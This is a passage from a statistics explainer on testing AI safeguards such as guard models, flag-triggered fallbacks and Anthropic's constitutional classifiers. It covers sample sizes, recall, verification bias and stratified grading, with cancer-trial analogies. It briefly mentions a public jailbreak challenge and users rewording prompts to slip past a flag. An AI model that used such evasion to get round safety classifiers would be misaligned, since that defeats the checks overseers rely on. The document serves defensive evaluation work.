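With the new tag, Haiku blocked safe steps 16.67 percentage points less often. It blocked every unsafe step with either tag. Half of the 64 steps were unsafe, so the average reduction over all steps was half as large, at 8.33 points. Replacing the tools' names with meaningless ones increased blocking by 22.92 points on safe steps and 11.46 points overall.

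The weight is one half because the researchers chose equal numbers of safe and unsafe steps. If 90% of an agent's steps were safe and the tag had the same effect on them, the average would be −15 points. Applying an average effect to another system therefore requires knowing the mix of cases behind it.

Dilution didn't weaken the statistical evidence here. The 95% range was −30.00 to −5.88 points for safe steps and about half as wide for all steps, at −15.05 to −2.49. Haiku's decisions on unsafe steps never varied, so they added no noise, but half of the calls contributed nothing to the estimate. In an all-inputs test of the invented service, the 99% of prompts that are unflagged also contribute nothing to the estimate, and they can add noise because a few of them produce harmful answers by chance.

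The size of Haiku's reaction may not be typical of guards. It comes from only six steps that Haiku blocked less often with the new tag. When the researchers repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, replacing the tag didn't change its average blocking rate.

### When the sample contains no harmful answers

Harmful answers are so rare among unflagged prompts that a sample may easily contain none. A sample with none limits how high the rate can plausibly be, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

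If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%, so

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

Suppose a tester of the invented service finds no harmful answers to 3,000 unflagged prompts. The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is then 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Across all 990,000 unflagged prompts, that rate would mean about 990 harmful answers, almost four times the actual 250 and nearly as many as the 1,000 that flagged prompts would produce without the fallback. With 250 harmful answers in the group, a sample of 3,000 will contain none 47% of the time.

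A larger sample lowers the bound but makes a clean result less likely. To lower the bound to 250, the tester would need about 11,900 unflagged prompts without a single harmful answer. If the actual rate were 250, this would happen only 5% of the time. The rule also applies only when the sample contains no harmful answers. One harmful answer in 3,000 prompts raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.74 and the bound from 990 to about 1,565.

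Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that don't appear in a drug trial. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it, but also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. Similarly, if a grader recognizes only half of the harmful AI answers, finding none in a sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to about 1,980 harmful answers overall, instead of 990.

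### Prompts that come in groups

These formulas treat every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable if the tester draws prompts one at a time from a million, but not if they draw whole accounts, conversations or hours of traffic. Someone who asks one harmful question may well ask several, so prompts from the same person tend to have similar outcomes.

If every group contributes m prompts, the effective sample size is

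n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same group. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

Suppose a tester takes ten prompts from each of 1,310 accounts, for 13,100 prompts per arm. With a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the sample gives as much information as about 4,700 independent prompts. The power falls from 80% to about 39%, and the tester would need almost 37,000 prompts per arm to get back to 80%. If all ten prompts from an account were exact copies and always drew the same kind of answer, the sample would give as much information as 1,310 independent prompts.

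Ignoring the groups also makes the result look more certain than it is. In this example, the true standard error is 1.67 times the calculated one. One solution is to estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping whole groups, which means drawing many new samples of groups from the data and measuring how much the result varies. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this because their 64 steps came from only 58 interactions. They first averaged Haiku's three decisions on each step so that repeated calls wouldn't count as additional steps.

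Copies can be hard to notice. A public set of recordings from LinuxArena, a test environment for AI agents, contains copies because different monitors judged the same actions, and the identification numbers don't show which recordings are copies. Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared the actions themselves and found 576 distinct recordings among 918.

Random sampling doesn't remove every problem caused by duplicate prompts. If a company's program sends the invented service 50,000 nearly identical requests to summarize invoices, a random sample of 13,100 prompts will include about 655 of them. That is the right proportion for an average over this month's traffic. But those 655 prompts provide little more information than a single prompt would about how the safeguard treats invoice summaries, and the company may cancel its subscription next month. A tester who wants to predict the safeguard's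 effect on future traffic should therefore treat them as one group.

Groups of unequal size can also change the estimate itself. In another test set that Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined, harmful interactions averaged 7.29 steps and harmless ones 1.65. The guard TS-Guard was right on 84.8% of steps, but its accuracy was only 72.4% when every interaction counted equally. Harmful interactions made up 37% of interactions but 72% of steps, so the 84.8% figure mostly reflects how the guard handled them. Which figure to use depends on whether the claim is about steps or interactions.

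### Extra refusals in Anthropic's production traffic

Anthropic used a random sample of real conversations to measure how many more refusals its constitutional classifiers caused. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a version that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by checking both prompts and answers for information about chemical weapons. The researchers sampled 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai and compared refusal rates with and without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

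Anthropic's announcement describes this increase as not statistically significant. This is less reassuring than it seems because the published error bars treat each refusal rate as a separate proportion, apparently ignoring that the arms used the same conversations. By this method, a rise of 0.38 points could be due to chance if Claude already refused more than about 0.8% of conversations on its own.

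Comparing the arms one conversation at a time could give a very different answer. A classifier that blocks answers can only add refusals. If 19 conversations changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way, the probability that all 19 would go in the same direction by chance is about 1 in 260,000, so the increase would be small but almost certainly real.

A random sample of a few dozen conversations is enough to reveal a large effect, such as an earlier prototype's refusal of about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. But an average increase of 0.38 points could still mean a serious problem for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable for chemistry questions. If chemistry made up 1% of conversations and all of the additional refusals fell there, the classifiers would block 38% of those conversations.

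The successor system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, has a lower published figure, but that figure is a flag rate, whereas the 0.38 points was a difference between two arms. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic ran the new classifiers in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, meaning that they processed live traffic without acting on their results. They flagged 0.05% of queries.

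If a classifier blocks everything it flags, its flag rate still gives an upper limit on the refusals it adds, which here would be 0.05% of queries. Anthropic can estimate this rate very precisely because it can count flags in a whole month of traffic without grading any answers. An effect this small would be hard to detect with an on-and-off test. If the model refused 1% of queries by itself and the arms contained different queries, detecting a rise of 0.05 percentage points would take about 640,000 queries per arm.

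Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The comparison is doubtful, partly because the first figure is a percentage of conversations and the second is a percentage of queries. If the classifier flagged 0.05% of queries independently, about 0.25% of five-query conversations would contain a flag. The two systems also guarded different models and screened for different content.

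*Constitutional Classifiers++* allows a closer comparison, because it reports a production refusal rate of 0.073% for its own version of the previous generation. The new system's rate of 0.050% is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) found vulnerabilities in them more often. The new classifiers may be a good compromise, but they probably reduce refusals by much less than 87%.

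### Effects that a random sample can and can't reveal

A large enough test on all inputs can rule out a large average effect, wherever in the traffic it occurs. This is its main advantage for safeguards such as refusal training. If a safeguard makes the model wrongly refuse one more question in a hundred, a test with 2,300 prompts per arm will probably detect the increase. A test restricted to flagged prompts would miss nearly all of the affected users.

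But an overall fall of 0.096 points could mean a fall of 9.6 points among flagged prompts and none among the rest, or a fall of 0.096 points in both groups. An increase in one group can also cancel out a decrease in the other. If the tester recorded the flags, splitting the sample helps somewhat. In the invented service, about 131 of the 13,100 prompts in each arm are flagged, and harmful answers to them fall from about 13 to 0 or 1. The unflagged prompts produce about three harmful answers per arm, too few to tell whether the safeguard halved or doubled the rate among them.

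A random sample will probably miss a very rare harm, however severe. Even if the sample includes an answer with instructions for a weapon, the calculation gives that answer the same weight as a mildly offensive joke that the grader also marked as harmful.

A random sample of inputs, however large, leaves out attackers who haven't arrived yet. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude guarded by constitutional classifiers. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the week. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. Participants were offered cash prizes and got feedback from a grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. A random sample of everyday conversations would be very unlikely to contain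 attempts like theirs, so a low rate of harmful answers in it is weak evidence about how the safeguard would perform against such attempts.

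## Testing only the flagged inputs

When a safeguard acts only on flagged inputs, most of a random sample of traffic contributes nothing to the estimate of its effect. A flagged-only test leaves those inputs out and compares the two arms on inputs drawn from the flagged group. For the invented service, where the fallback lowers the rate of harmful answers to flagged prompts from 10% to 0.4%, the earlier sample-size formula gives

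n = 2.80² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.004 × 0.996] / 0.096² ≈ 80

prompts per arm, compared with 13,100 in the all-inputs test. The grader reads 160 answers instead of 26,200.

The figure of 80 is rough because the formula assumes that the observed difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when counts are small. Here the tester should expect about 8 harmful answers with the fallback off and 0.3 with it on, so the second count will usually be zero, the lowest possible value. Fisher's exact test avoids the bell curve by counting the ways the harmful answers could have been split between the two arms. With 80 prompts per arm, it requires at least six harmful answers against none for significance, and it detects the fallback's effect about 74% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Reaching 80% would take nearly 90 prompts per arm.

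A test of this size can detect the effect but can't measure it precisely. The 95% range extends almost 7 points on either side of the estimated 9.6-point drop, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 16 points. Narrowing the range to one point on either side takes about 3,600 prompts per arm, which the service can supply from its 10,000 flagged prompts.

### How much smaller the test can be

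Medical statisticians studied this saving for drugs that work only on some tumors. In 2004, Richard Simon of the US National Cancer Institute and Aboubakar Maitournam compared two kinds of clinical trial. An untargeted trial enrolls every patient, while a targeted one enrolls only those who test positive for a biomarker, a measurable feature that predicts whether the drug will help. Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen (2017), in *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III*, give their approximation for the ratio of the two trial sizes. With λ as the share of patients who test positive, and Δ_F and Δ_U as the drug's effects on positive and negative patients, it is

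untargeted size / targeted size ≈ 1 / [λ + (1 − λ) × Δ_U/Δ_F]²

The expression in brackets is the average effect on all patients as a fraction of the effect on positive patients. It is squared because a trial needs four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. If the drug does nothing for negative patients, the ratio is 1/λ², or 16 when a quarter of patients test positive. If it works half as well for them, the ratio is 4/(λ + 1)², or 2.56. If it works equally well for everyone, the ratio is 1, so targeting doesn't reduce the number of patients the trial needs.

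Simon (2007), in *Re-Examination of Study Designs for Early Clinical Trials of Molecularly Targeted Drugs*, worked out two cases. For the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, he assumed that one-year survival would rise from 67% to 80.5% in the 25% of patients who test positive. For the lung cancer drug gefitinib, he assumed that it would rise by 20 percentage points in the 10% of patients with a certain mutation. Two untargeted gefitinib trials with 2,130 patients had found no benefit, but on Simon's assumption such a trial needed more than 25,000 patients.

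| Effect being tested | Share affected (λ) | All inputs or patients, per arm | Affected group only, per arm | Ratio | 1/λ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trastuzumab on survival | 25% | 4,025 | 234 | 17 | 16 |
| Gefitinib on survival | 10% | 12,806 | 138 | 93 | 100 |
| Fallback doubles poor answers to flagged prompts | 1% | 1,400,000 | 196 | 7,200 | 10,000 |
| Fallback prevents harmful answers | 1% | 13,100 | 80 | 164 | 10,000 |

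The first three ratios are fairly close to 1/λ², but the last is far below it, because 1/λ² assumes equal noise (variation due to chance) per input in both groups. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the noise is p(1 − p). Unflagged prompts also get poor answers, at a rate of 10%, so a flagged prompt is only somewhat noisier than an average one.

Harmful answers are different because flagged prompts produce most of them. Restricting the test to flagged prompts makes the effect 100 times as large, but it also makes each prompt much noisier. If harmful answers were rare even among flagged prompts and never occurred elsewhere, the noise would also grow by a factor of 100, and the saving would fall from 1/λ² to 1/λ. The general formula is

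ratio = (1/λ²) × (noise per input over all inputs / noise per flagged input)

where each noise figure is the sum for the two arms. For the fallback, this is 10,000 × 0.00154 / 0.0940, or 164. It exceeds 1/λ = 100 mainly because the missed prompts produce 250 harmful answers in each arm. These add about a third of the noise in the all-inputs test, and the flagged-only test avoids them.

False alarms also shrink the measured effect within the flagged group, because four out of five flagged prompts are harmless and never get a harmful answer. Among the harmful ones, the fallback lowers the rate of harmful answers from 50% to 2%. By the same formula, a test using only flagged prompts confirmed as harmful would need about ten per arm, but someone would have to read about 100 flagged prompts to find those 20.

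All of these ratios compare tests of different claims. Suppose a safeguard prevents 960 harmful answers in the flagged group and causes 960 in the unflagged group. Its average effect is zero, so the targeted test is infinitely more efficient according to the formula. But that test would show a large benefit even though the safeguard doesn't reduce the total number of harmful answers.

### The cost of finding flagged inputs

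Testing only the flagged inputs requires finding them first. Antoniou and colleagues note that Simon and Maitournam's comparison therefore also includes the number of patients screened, which is the number needed for the trial divided by λ. For the invented service, finding 160 flagged prompts requires screening about 16,000, compared with 26,200 prompts in the all-inputs test. This reduces the number of answers to grade by a factor of 164 but the number of prompts processed by a factor of only 1.6.

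This explains why Deng and colleagues give a smaller gain for website experiments. They estimate that analyzing only affected users cuts the variance by a factor of about 1/λ, or 20 when 5% of users are affected. They hold total traffic fixed, so the smaller analysis has fewer users, which cancels one of the two factors of 1/λ.

Screening is usually cheap for an AI service, because the classifier runs on every prompt anyway. If grading an answer costs $1 and classifying a prompt costs a tenth of a cent, the flagged-only test costs $176, even if the tester reclassifies all 16,000 prompts. The all-inputs test costs $26,200 in grading alone. A small service may have to wait to collect enough flagged prompts, since 5,000 prompts a month at the same flag rate would yield only 50.

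The comparison changes if the treatment also affects the negative group. Simon's slides include a case in which 10% of patients have the drug's target, and the test for it is right 90% of the time both for patients who have the target and for those who don't. If the drug does nothing for the others, Simon calculates that a targeted trial enrolls 25 times fewer patients and screens 4.5 times fewer. If it works half as well for them, the targeted trial has to screen three times as many patients as the untargeted one. (Some other rows of the first calculation seem to be missing a square. With 25% of patients carrying the target, the slides give an enrollment ratio of 3.0, but the formula gives 9.)

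Finding the affected inputs takes more work when a tester has to produce both outputs and compare them. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* describes this problem at Amazon, where there can be billions of observations a day. It proposes comparing outputs for a random sample of visits to each product page to estimate what share of that page's visits the new system affects. In simulations, a sample of no more than 0.1% of visits was enough to make the resulting bias negligible. In a real experiment, the method reduced the standard error by 36%, about the same reduction as would come from 2.5 times the traffic.

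### Carrying the result back to all traffic

Companies that run experiments on their users call this design trigger analysis, because it keeps only the data in which someone triggered the new feature. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe its use at Microsoft, where teams had to provide such an analysis for any feature that affected less than 20% of traffic. To estimate the effect on all traffic, analysts use the shortened formula from earlier, multiplying the effect in the triggered group by that group's share. This gives the correct −0.096 points for the invented service, where every prompt counts equally and the fallback does nothing to unflagged prompts. The formula can fail when an analyst averages within each user first and then across users, as in this example from Deng and Hu about the time a search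 feature saves:

| | Sessions | Triggered sessions | Saving in the triggered session | Average saving per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 ms | 50 ms |
| User 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 ms | 2 ms |

The average of the two users' savings is (50 + 2) / 2 = 26 milliseconds. The shortcut multiplies the average of their savings in triggered sessions, 60 milliseconds, by the average of their shares of sessions that were triggered, (1/2 + 1/10) / 2 = 0.3, which gives only 18 milliseconds.

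The shortcut fails because the user with the larger saving also triggers the feature in a larger share of sessions. Multiplying the two averages ignores this correlation, which accounts for the missing 8 milliseconds. The correct method is to multiply each user's saving by that user's trigger rate before averaging. If every session counted equally instead, the average saving would be 120/12 = 10 milliseconds, and the shortcut would also give 60 × 2/12 = 10.

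An AI company could make the same mistake by reporting the average reduction in harmful answers per account. An account used mainly for attacks has more flagged prompts than an office account with an occasional false alarm, and the safeguard probably has a larger effect on each one. Deng and Hu report that the shortcut's estimate sometimes fell outside the 95% range they got from analyzing all users.

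Even the correct formula doesn't always improve precision. In a Microsoft experiment in which 65% of users triggered the feature, a user-level analysis with the exact formula had 49% more variance than a plain comparison of all users. Deng and Hu's better method uses the untriggered sessions to remove noise. If the feature can't affect those sessions, any difference in them between the arms must be due to chance, so an analyst can subtract some multiple of it from the estimated effect. Combining this method with the exact formula gave 61% less variance than the plain comparison.

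The same idea works for a sample of all the invented service's traffic. Suppose the "off" arm has 16 harmful answers, including 3 to unflagged prompts, and the "on" arm has 6, including 5 to unflagged prompts. The raw difference is 10. The fallback can't have caused the two extra harmful answers to unflagged prompts in the "on" arm, so the tester can correct the difference to 12, which is the difference among flagged prompts alone.

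If a fallback stays on after a flag, a test limited to the flagged messages would miss its effect on later ones. Deng and Hu distinguish an analysis that keeps only triggered sessions from a broader one that keeps everything a user does after first triggering the feature. The narrower analysis is more precise. In an experiment that affected 5.3% of users but only 1.3% of sessions, its variance was 1.75% of that of a comparison of all users, against 4.40% for the broader analysis. But the narrower analysis assumes that the effect ends with the session. At LinkedIn, Chen and colleagues use the broader kind, counting a triggered user's activity even on days without a trigger, because the effect can differ between days with and without one. The equivalent for a fallback that stays on is to keep every message from the first flag to the end of the conversation.

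### When the flagged group is enough

Testing only flagged inputs is enough to establish a safeguard's effect on all inputs if the safeguard is an external gate that doesn't change how unflagged inputs are processed. The invented service's fallback is such a gate, so Δ_U is zero by design and the whole effect is λΔ_F. A tester still has to check separately that the program works this way, but doesn't need to grade thousands of unflagged answers to estimate Δ_U.

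The argument applies only to outcomes that the gate does not change for unflagged inputs. If the service holds each answer until the classifier has checked it, unflagged answers have the same wording but arrive later, so the argument works for harm but not for speed.

Users' reactions can also invalidate the argument. *Network experimentation at scale* assumes that the outcome of an untriggered unit doesn't depend on the treatment given to it or any other unit. Someone who gets a weak answer from the fallback model may reword the request until the flag misses it. The gate treats the new prompt like any other unflagged one, but it wouldn't exist without the safeguard. If 300 people did this, the flag missed half of the rewordings and the main model answered half of those harmfully, there would be 75 more harmful answers, and the fallback would prevent about 885 instead of 960. A test on recorded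 prompts can't detect this, whichever group they come from.

The argument also doesn't limit the number of missed prompts. If the classifier missed 8,000 harmful prompts instead of 500, the flagged-only test would give the same results, because the fallback's effect on flagged prompts would be the same. But recall would be 20%, and the 96% reduction among flagged prompts would amount to an overall reduction of only 19%.

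Medical trials that enroll only patients who test positive have the same gap. They provide no data on how well a drug works in patients who test negative, as Simon (2013) notes in *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology*. Researchers often choose this design because they expect the drug not to help those patients, but *Value-based and benefit-based strategies in deciding to bring a test into use* objects that this expectation "is no empirical proof". The case for testing only flagged inputs is stronger when a gate leaves the unflagged path unchanged, because a programmer can inspect that path, while biologists have no comparable way to inspect what a drug does in a tumor.

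### Why recall looks perfect

Recall can't be calculated from flagged prompts alone, because it also depends on how many harmful prompts the safeguard missed. In the invented service, the grader reads all 10,000 flagged prompts and finds 2,000 harmful ones. Another 500 harmful prompts were never flagged, so the true recall is 2,000 / 2,500, or 80%. A tester who counted only the flagged prompts would get 2,000 / 2,000, or 100%.

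Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors use the definitive test mainly on people who tested positive on an easier one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Robert Greenes and Colin Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had unrecognized verification bias.

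The bias also makes the classifier look worse at handling harmless prompts. It leaves 99.2% of harmless prompts unflagged, but it seems to flag every one because all 8,000 that the grader has read were flagged.

Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, the method takes the proportions of people with and without the disease among those whom doctors checked, and uses them to estimate the numbers among the rest. For one yes-or-no test, the tester works out the proportions separately for positive and negative results, and so needs to check at least some of the negatives.

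Suppose the grader also reads a random 1% of the unflagged prompts, or 9,900, and finds 5 harmful ones, the expected number. Each prompt in this sample represents 100 unflagged prompts, while each flagged prompt represents only itself.

| What the tester does | Harmful prompts counted (flagged / unflagged) | Apparent recall | Apparent share of harmless prompts left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades flagged prompts only | 2,000 / 0 | 100% | 0% |
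| Adds 1% of unflagged prompts without weighting them | 2,000 / 5 | 99.8% | 55% |
| Multiplies the unflagged counts by 100 | 2,000 / 500 | 80% | 99.2% |

The second row shows that grading some unflagged prompts isn't enough, because simply pooling them with the flagged ones would still give a recall of almost 100%.

The corrected estimate is right on average but very uncertain, because it depends on only five prompts. Finding five is consistent with about 160 to 1,170 missed prompts in the whole group, so recall could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. The simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* examine this problem, which is worst when a test misses few cases. The correction also requires the grader to choose unflagged prompts without regard to whether they are harmful. If the grader reads only prompts that users complained about,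 multiplying by 100 does not give a valid estimate.

Checking flagged prompts more carefully than unflagged ones causes another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. An AI company might do this by having experts read the flagged prompts while a cheap model quickly checks the rest. If that model caught only half of the missed prompts, the corrected estimate of missed prompts would be 250 instead of 500, and recall would seem to be 89%.

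### Test sets chosen by the safeguard's own classifier

Verification bias can also enter before anyone grades an answer. A company that wants a set of real harmful prompts will find it easier to collect them from flagged traffic, because only one in 1,980 unflagged prompts is harmful. The company can use this set to measure how the fallback affects flagged prompts, since those are the prompts it acts on. But using the set to measure the classifier's recall is circular, because it contains only prompts the classifier flagged.

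The circularity is harder to notice when the company tests a new version of the classifier. Suppose the old version flagged 2,000 of 2,500 harmful prompts, and the company tests the new version on only those 2,000. The new version flags 1,900 of them, so it seems slightly worse, with 95% recall against 100%. If it also catches 250 of the 500 prompts that the old version missed, its true recall is 2,150 / 2,500, or 86%, which is better than the old version's 80%. If it catches none of them, its true recall is 76%. The test set can't distinguish these cases because it contains none of those 500 prompts.

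Using a different classifier to select the test prompts may not solve the problem. If another company's classifier learned from similar examples, it may miss the same disguised requests. A test set it selected would then make both classifiers look better than they are.

Training data can also cause circularity. Simon insists that the data used to develop a classifier be separate from the data used to test a treatment in the groups it defines. Otherwise, the classifier may have learned accidental features of those cases. Similarly, prompts from an attack used to train a safeguard shouldn't reappear in its test, even slightly reworded. A separate test set is still circular if the same flag selected both sets, so the tester also needs harmful prompts found without the flag.

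### Trastuzumab and the patients who tested negative

The history of trastuzumab (Herceptin) shows how hard it can be to learn about a group that the main trials left out. The drug is an antibody that attaches to HER2, a protein that about 15% of invasive breast cancers overproduce. Laboratories stain the tumor for the protein and score it from 0 to 3+, or count copies of the HER2 gene with a method called FISH. A tumor is HER2-positive if it scores 3+ or has enough extra copies of the gene.

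*HER2 Status and Benefit from Adjuvant Trastuzumab in Breast Cancer* reports that the first trials in patients whose cancer had spread enrolled only those with HER2 scores of 2+ or 3+, and that later studies found a benefit only in tumors with extra copies of the HER2 gene. *The survival benefit of adjuvant trastuzumab with or without chemotherapy* reports that in one of the first trials, survival was 25.1 months with trastuzumab and chemotherapy, compared with 20.3 months with chemotherapy alone.

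Two larger trials, NSABP B-31 and N9831, then tested trastuzumab in HER2-positive patients after surgery. *NSABP B-47/NRG Oncology Phase III Randomized Trial Comparing Adjuvant Chemotherapy* (Fehrenbacher, Cecchini and colleagues) reports that in the two trials combined, 73.7% of the women who received the drug were alive and free of disease after ten years, compared with 62.2% of those who did not. This was strong evidence that trastuzumab helps women with HER2-positive tumors, but the trials weren't designed to study anyone else.

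B-31 and N9831 included some apparently HER2-negative women by accident. Local laboratories had decided who could join B-31, and when a central laboratory retested 1,787 of the tumors, it found 174 that weren't positive by either method. The drug seemed to help these women at least as much as the others. Those who received it had about a third of the risk of recurrence or death of those who didn't (relative risk 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.80). Among 103 women in N9831 with negative retests, the risk was roughly half as high with the drug, but the result wasn't statistically significant. Louis Fehrenbacher, who later led the follow-up trial, told MDedge that the B-31 results were "bewildering", because researchers had expected only women with extra copies of the gene to benefit.

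Researchers debated two plausible explanations at a 2008 meeting covered by CancerNetwork. Trastuzumab might work at much lower levels of HER2 than previously thought, or the retests might have wrongly classified positive tumors as negative. The second explanation deserved serious consideration because every woman in the group had first tested positive at a local laboratory. If 1,700 of the 1,787 tumors were truly positive and the retest missed only 5% of them, the "negative" group would have contained 85 positive tumors and 87 truly negative ones, so about half of the group would have been misclassified.

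A tester of a two-stage safeguard could face the same problem if they used the prompts that a first classifier flags and a more careful one clears as a convenient sample of the unflagged group. These are the most suspicious prompts in that group, and some are probably harmful prompts that the second classifier misjudged. An effect on them would be weak evidence of an effect on ordinary unflagged traffic.

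To settle the question, Fehrenbacher and colleagues started a trial, NSABP B-47, in 2011. They enrolled 3,270 women whose tumors had scored 1+ or 2+ and didn't qualify as HER2-positive, and randomly assigned half to chemotherapy alone and half to chemotherapy with trastuzumab. After five years, an estimated 89.8% of the women who got trastuzumab were alive without invasive disease, compared with 89.2% of those who didn't. The rate of recurrence, new cancer or death with trastuzumab was 0.98 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.25).

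This range rules out benefits close to those the retested women had seemed to get, but not a reduction of up to 24%. The women who received the drug showed no sign of living longer either. Of these women, 61 died, compared with 48 of those who didn't receive it, a difference that could be due to chance. Fehrenbacher and colleagues conclude that trastuzumab doesn't benefit women without HER2-positive tumors. But they enrolled nobody whose tumor scored 0, so for those women the conclusion depends on the biological argument that a drug aimed at HER2 is unlikely to work better in tumors with even less HER2.

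## Sampling flagged and unflagged inputs at different rates

Fehrenbacher and colleagues had to start a new trial because the main trastuzumab trials had left out women who tested negative. A stratified test of a safeguard includes both flagged and unflagged inputs from the start but samples each group at its own rate. The tester can therefore grade plenty of flagged inputs, which are rare, and still learn something about the unflagged ones.

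### Drawing the sample and weighting the results

The tester uses the frozen flag to put every input into exactly one group, decides how many inputs to grade from each group, and draws them at random. Grading works best if the two samples are shuffled together first. Dimm warns in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* that reviewers may judge borderline cases differently if one batch contains many relevant items and the other almost none.

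After grading, the tester multiplies each group's count by the inverse of its sampling rate. If the tester graded one flagged prompt in ten, each of them stands for ten. Here is the calculation for the invented service, with 11,000 graded prompts:

| Group | Prompts | Graded | Weight | Harmful prompts found | Estimated harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
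| Unflagged | 990,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 5 | 495 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | | 205 | 2,495 |

The estimated recall is 2,000 / 2,495, or 80%. The same weights work for any other outcome, such as the number of wrongful refusals.

### Why the interval depends on five prompts

With five missed prompts, recall could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, as in the earlier correction for verification bias. The exact 95% range for a count of five is about 1.6 to 11.7, and multiplying by 99 gives 161 to 1,155 missed prompts.

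This calculation treats the 2,000 flagged harmful prompts as a known number, although it is also an estimate. To see how much that matters, call the estimated number of flagged harmful prompts F and the estimated number of missed prompts M. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, derives recall intervals for document searches, and his approximation for the variance (the square of the standard error) is

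Var(recall) ≈ [M² × Var(F) + F² × Var(M)] / (F + M)⁴

The standard errors of F and M are about 120 and 220 prompts. With these values, the formula gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points for recall, and uncertainty about M accounts for 98% of the variance. Grading the remaining 9,000 flagged prompts would leave the standard error at about 7.1 points. If the tester graded 40,000 unflagged prompts instead of 10,000 and found 20 harmful ones, the range would narrow to between 72% and 87%.

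Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate gives a range of 66% to 94% here, but this method fails when the sample contains very few missed prompts. If it contains none, the method gives a recall of 100% with a margin of error of zero. Webber recalculated results from a 2009 contest between document search teams and found that the method put the upper limit for one team's recall at 107%, even though the team had missed documents known to be relevant. In his simulations of large legal searches, intervals that should have contained the true recall 95% of the time did so only 86% of the time.

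Webber recommends a simulation instead. A computer draws a plausible total number of relevant items for each group, based on that group's sample, then calculates recall from the two totals. It repeats this 40,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method in effect adds half a relevant item and half an irrelevant one to each sample before drawing, so that a count of zero in the sample isn't treated as proof of zero in the group. For the invented service, the interval for recall is about 65% to 91%.

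Reporting only the estimate also rewards careless testing, because a small sample is more likely to contain no missed prompts, which makes recall look perfect. A sample of 1,000 unflagged prompts from the invented service would contain no missed prompts 60% of the time.

### Dividing the grading budget

Grading another prompt from a group helps more if the group is large and its prompts vary. For estimating a total, the most efficient division is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives each group a share of the budget in proportion to

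N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of prompts in the group and p is the share that are harmful. For the flagged group, this is 10,000 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 4,000. For the unflagged group, p is only 0.0505%, so the result is 990,000 × 0.0225, or about 22,200. The flagged group therefore gets 4,000 / 26,200, or about 15% of the budget, although it receives 1% of the traffic. One flagged prompt in five is harmful, so a tester can't predict the grade of a flagged prompt nearly as well as that of an unflagged one, which is almost certainly harmless.

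The best division for counting harmful prompts isn't the best one for estimating recall. This table shows the standard errors for several ways to spend a budget of 11,000 prompts:

| Flagged prompts graded | Unflagged prompts graded | Standard error of the number of harmful prompts | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 (random sample of all traffic) | About 10,890 | 474 | 7.6 points |
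| 470 (4%) | 10,530 | 281 | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 (9%) | 10,000 | 252 | 7.1 points |
| 1,680 (15%) | 9,320 | 246 | 7.4 points |
| 5,500 (50%) | 5,500 | 301 | 9.6 points |

For estimating recall, the best share of grading to give the flagged group is only about 4%. An error of 100 in the estimated number of missed harmful prompts changes the recall estimate by about 3.2 points, while the same error for flagged harmful prompts changes it by only 0.8 points, so more of the grading should go to unflagged prompts. Webber suggests giving 20% of the grading to retrieved documents and 80% to the others, which was close to the best division across the searches he examined. Relevant documents were more common in those searches than harmful prompts are here, but his rule would still give a standard error of 7.6 points.

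Small departures from the best division therefore add little to the standard error. Sampling the two groups at different rates also helps little if the tester only wants to know recall. Compared with a random sample, the best division cuts the standard error for the number of harmful prompts almost in half, but it only reduces the standard error for recall from 7.6 to 7.0 percentage points, because the tester still has to find the missed prompts among 990,000 others.

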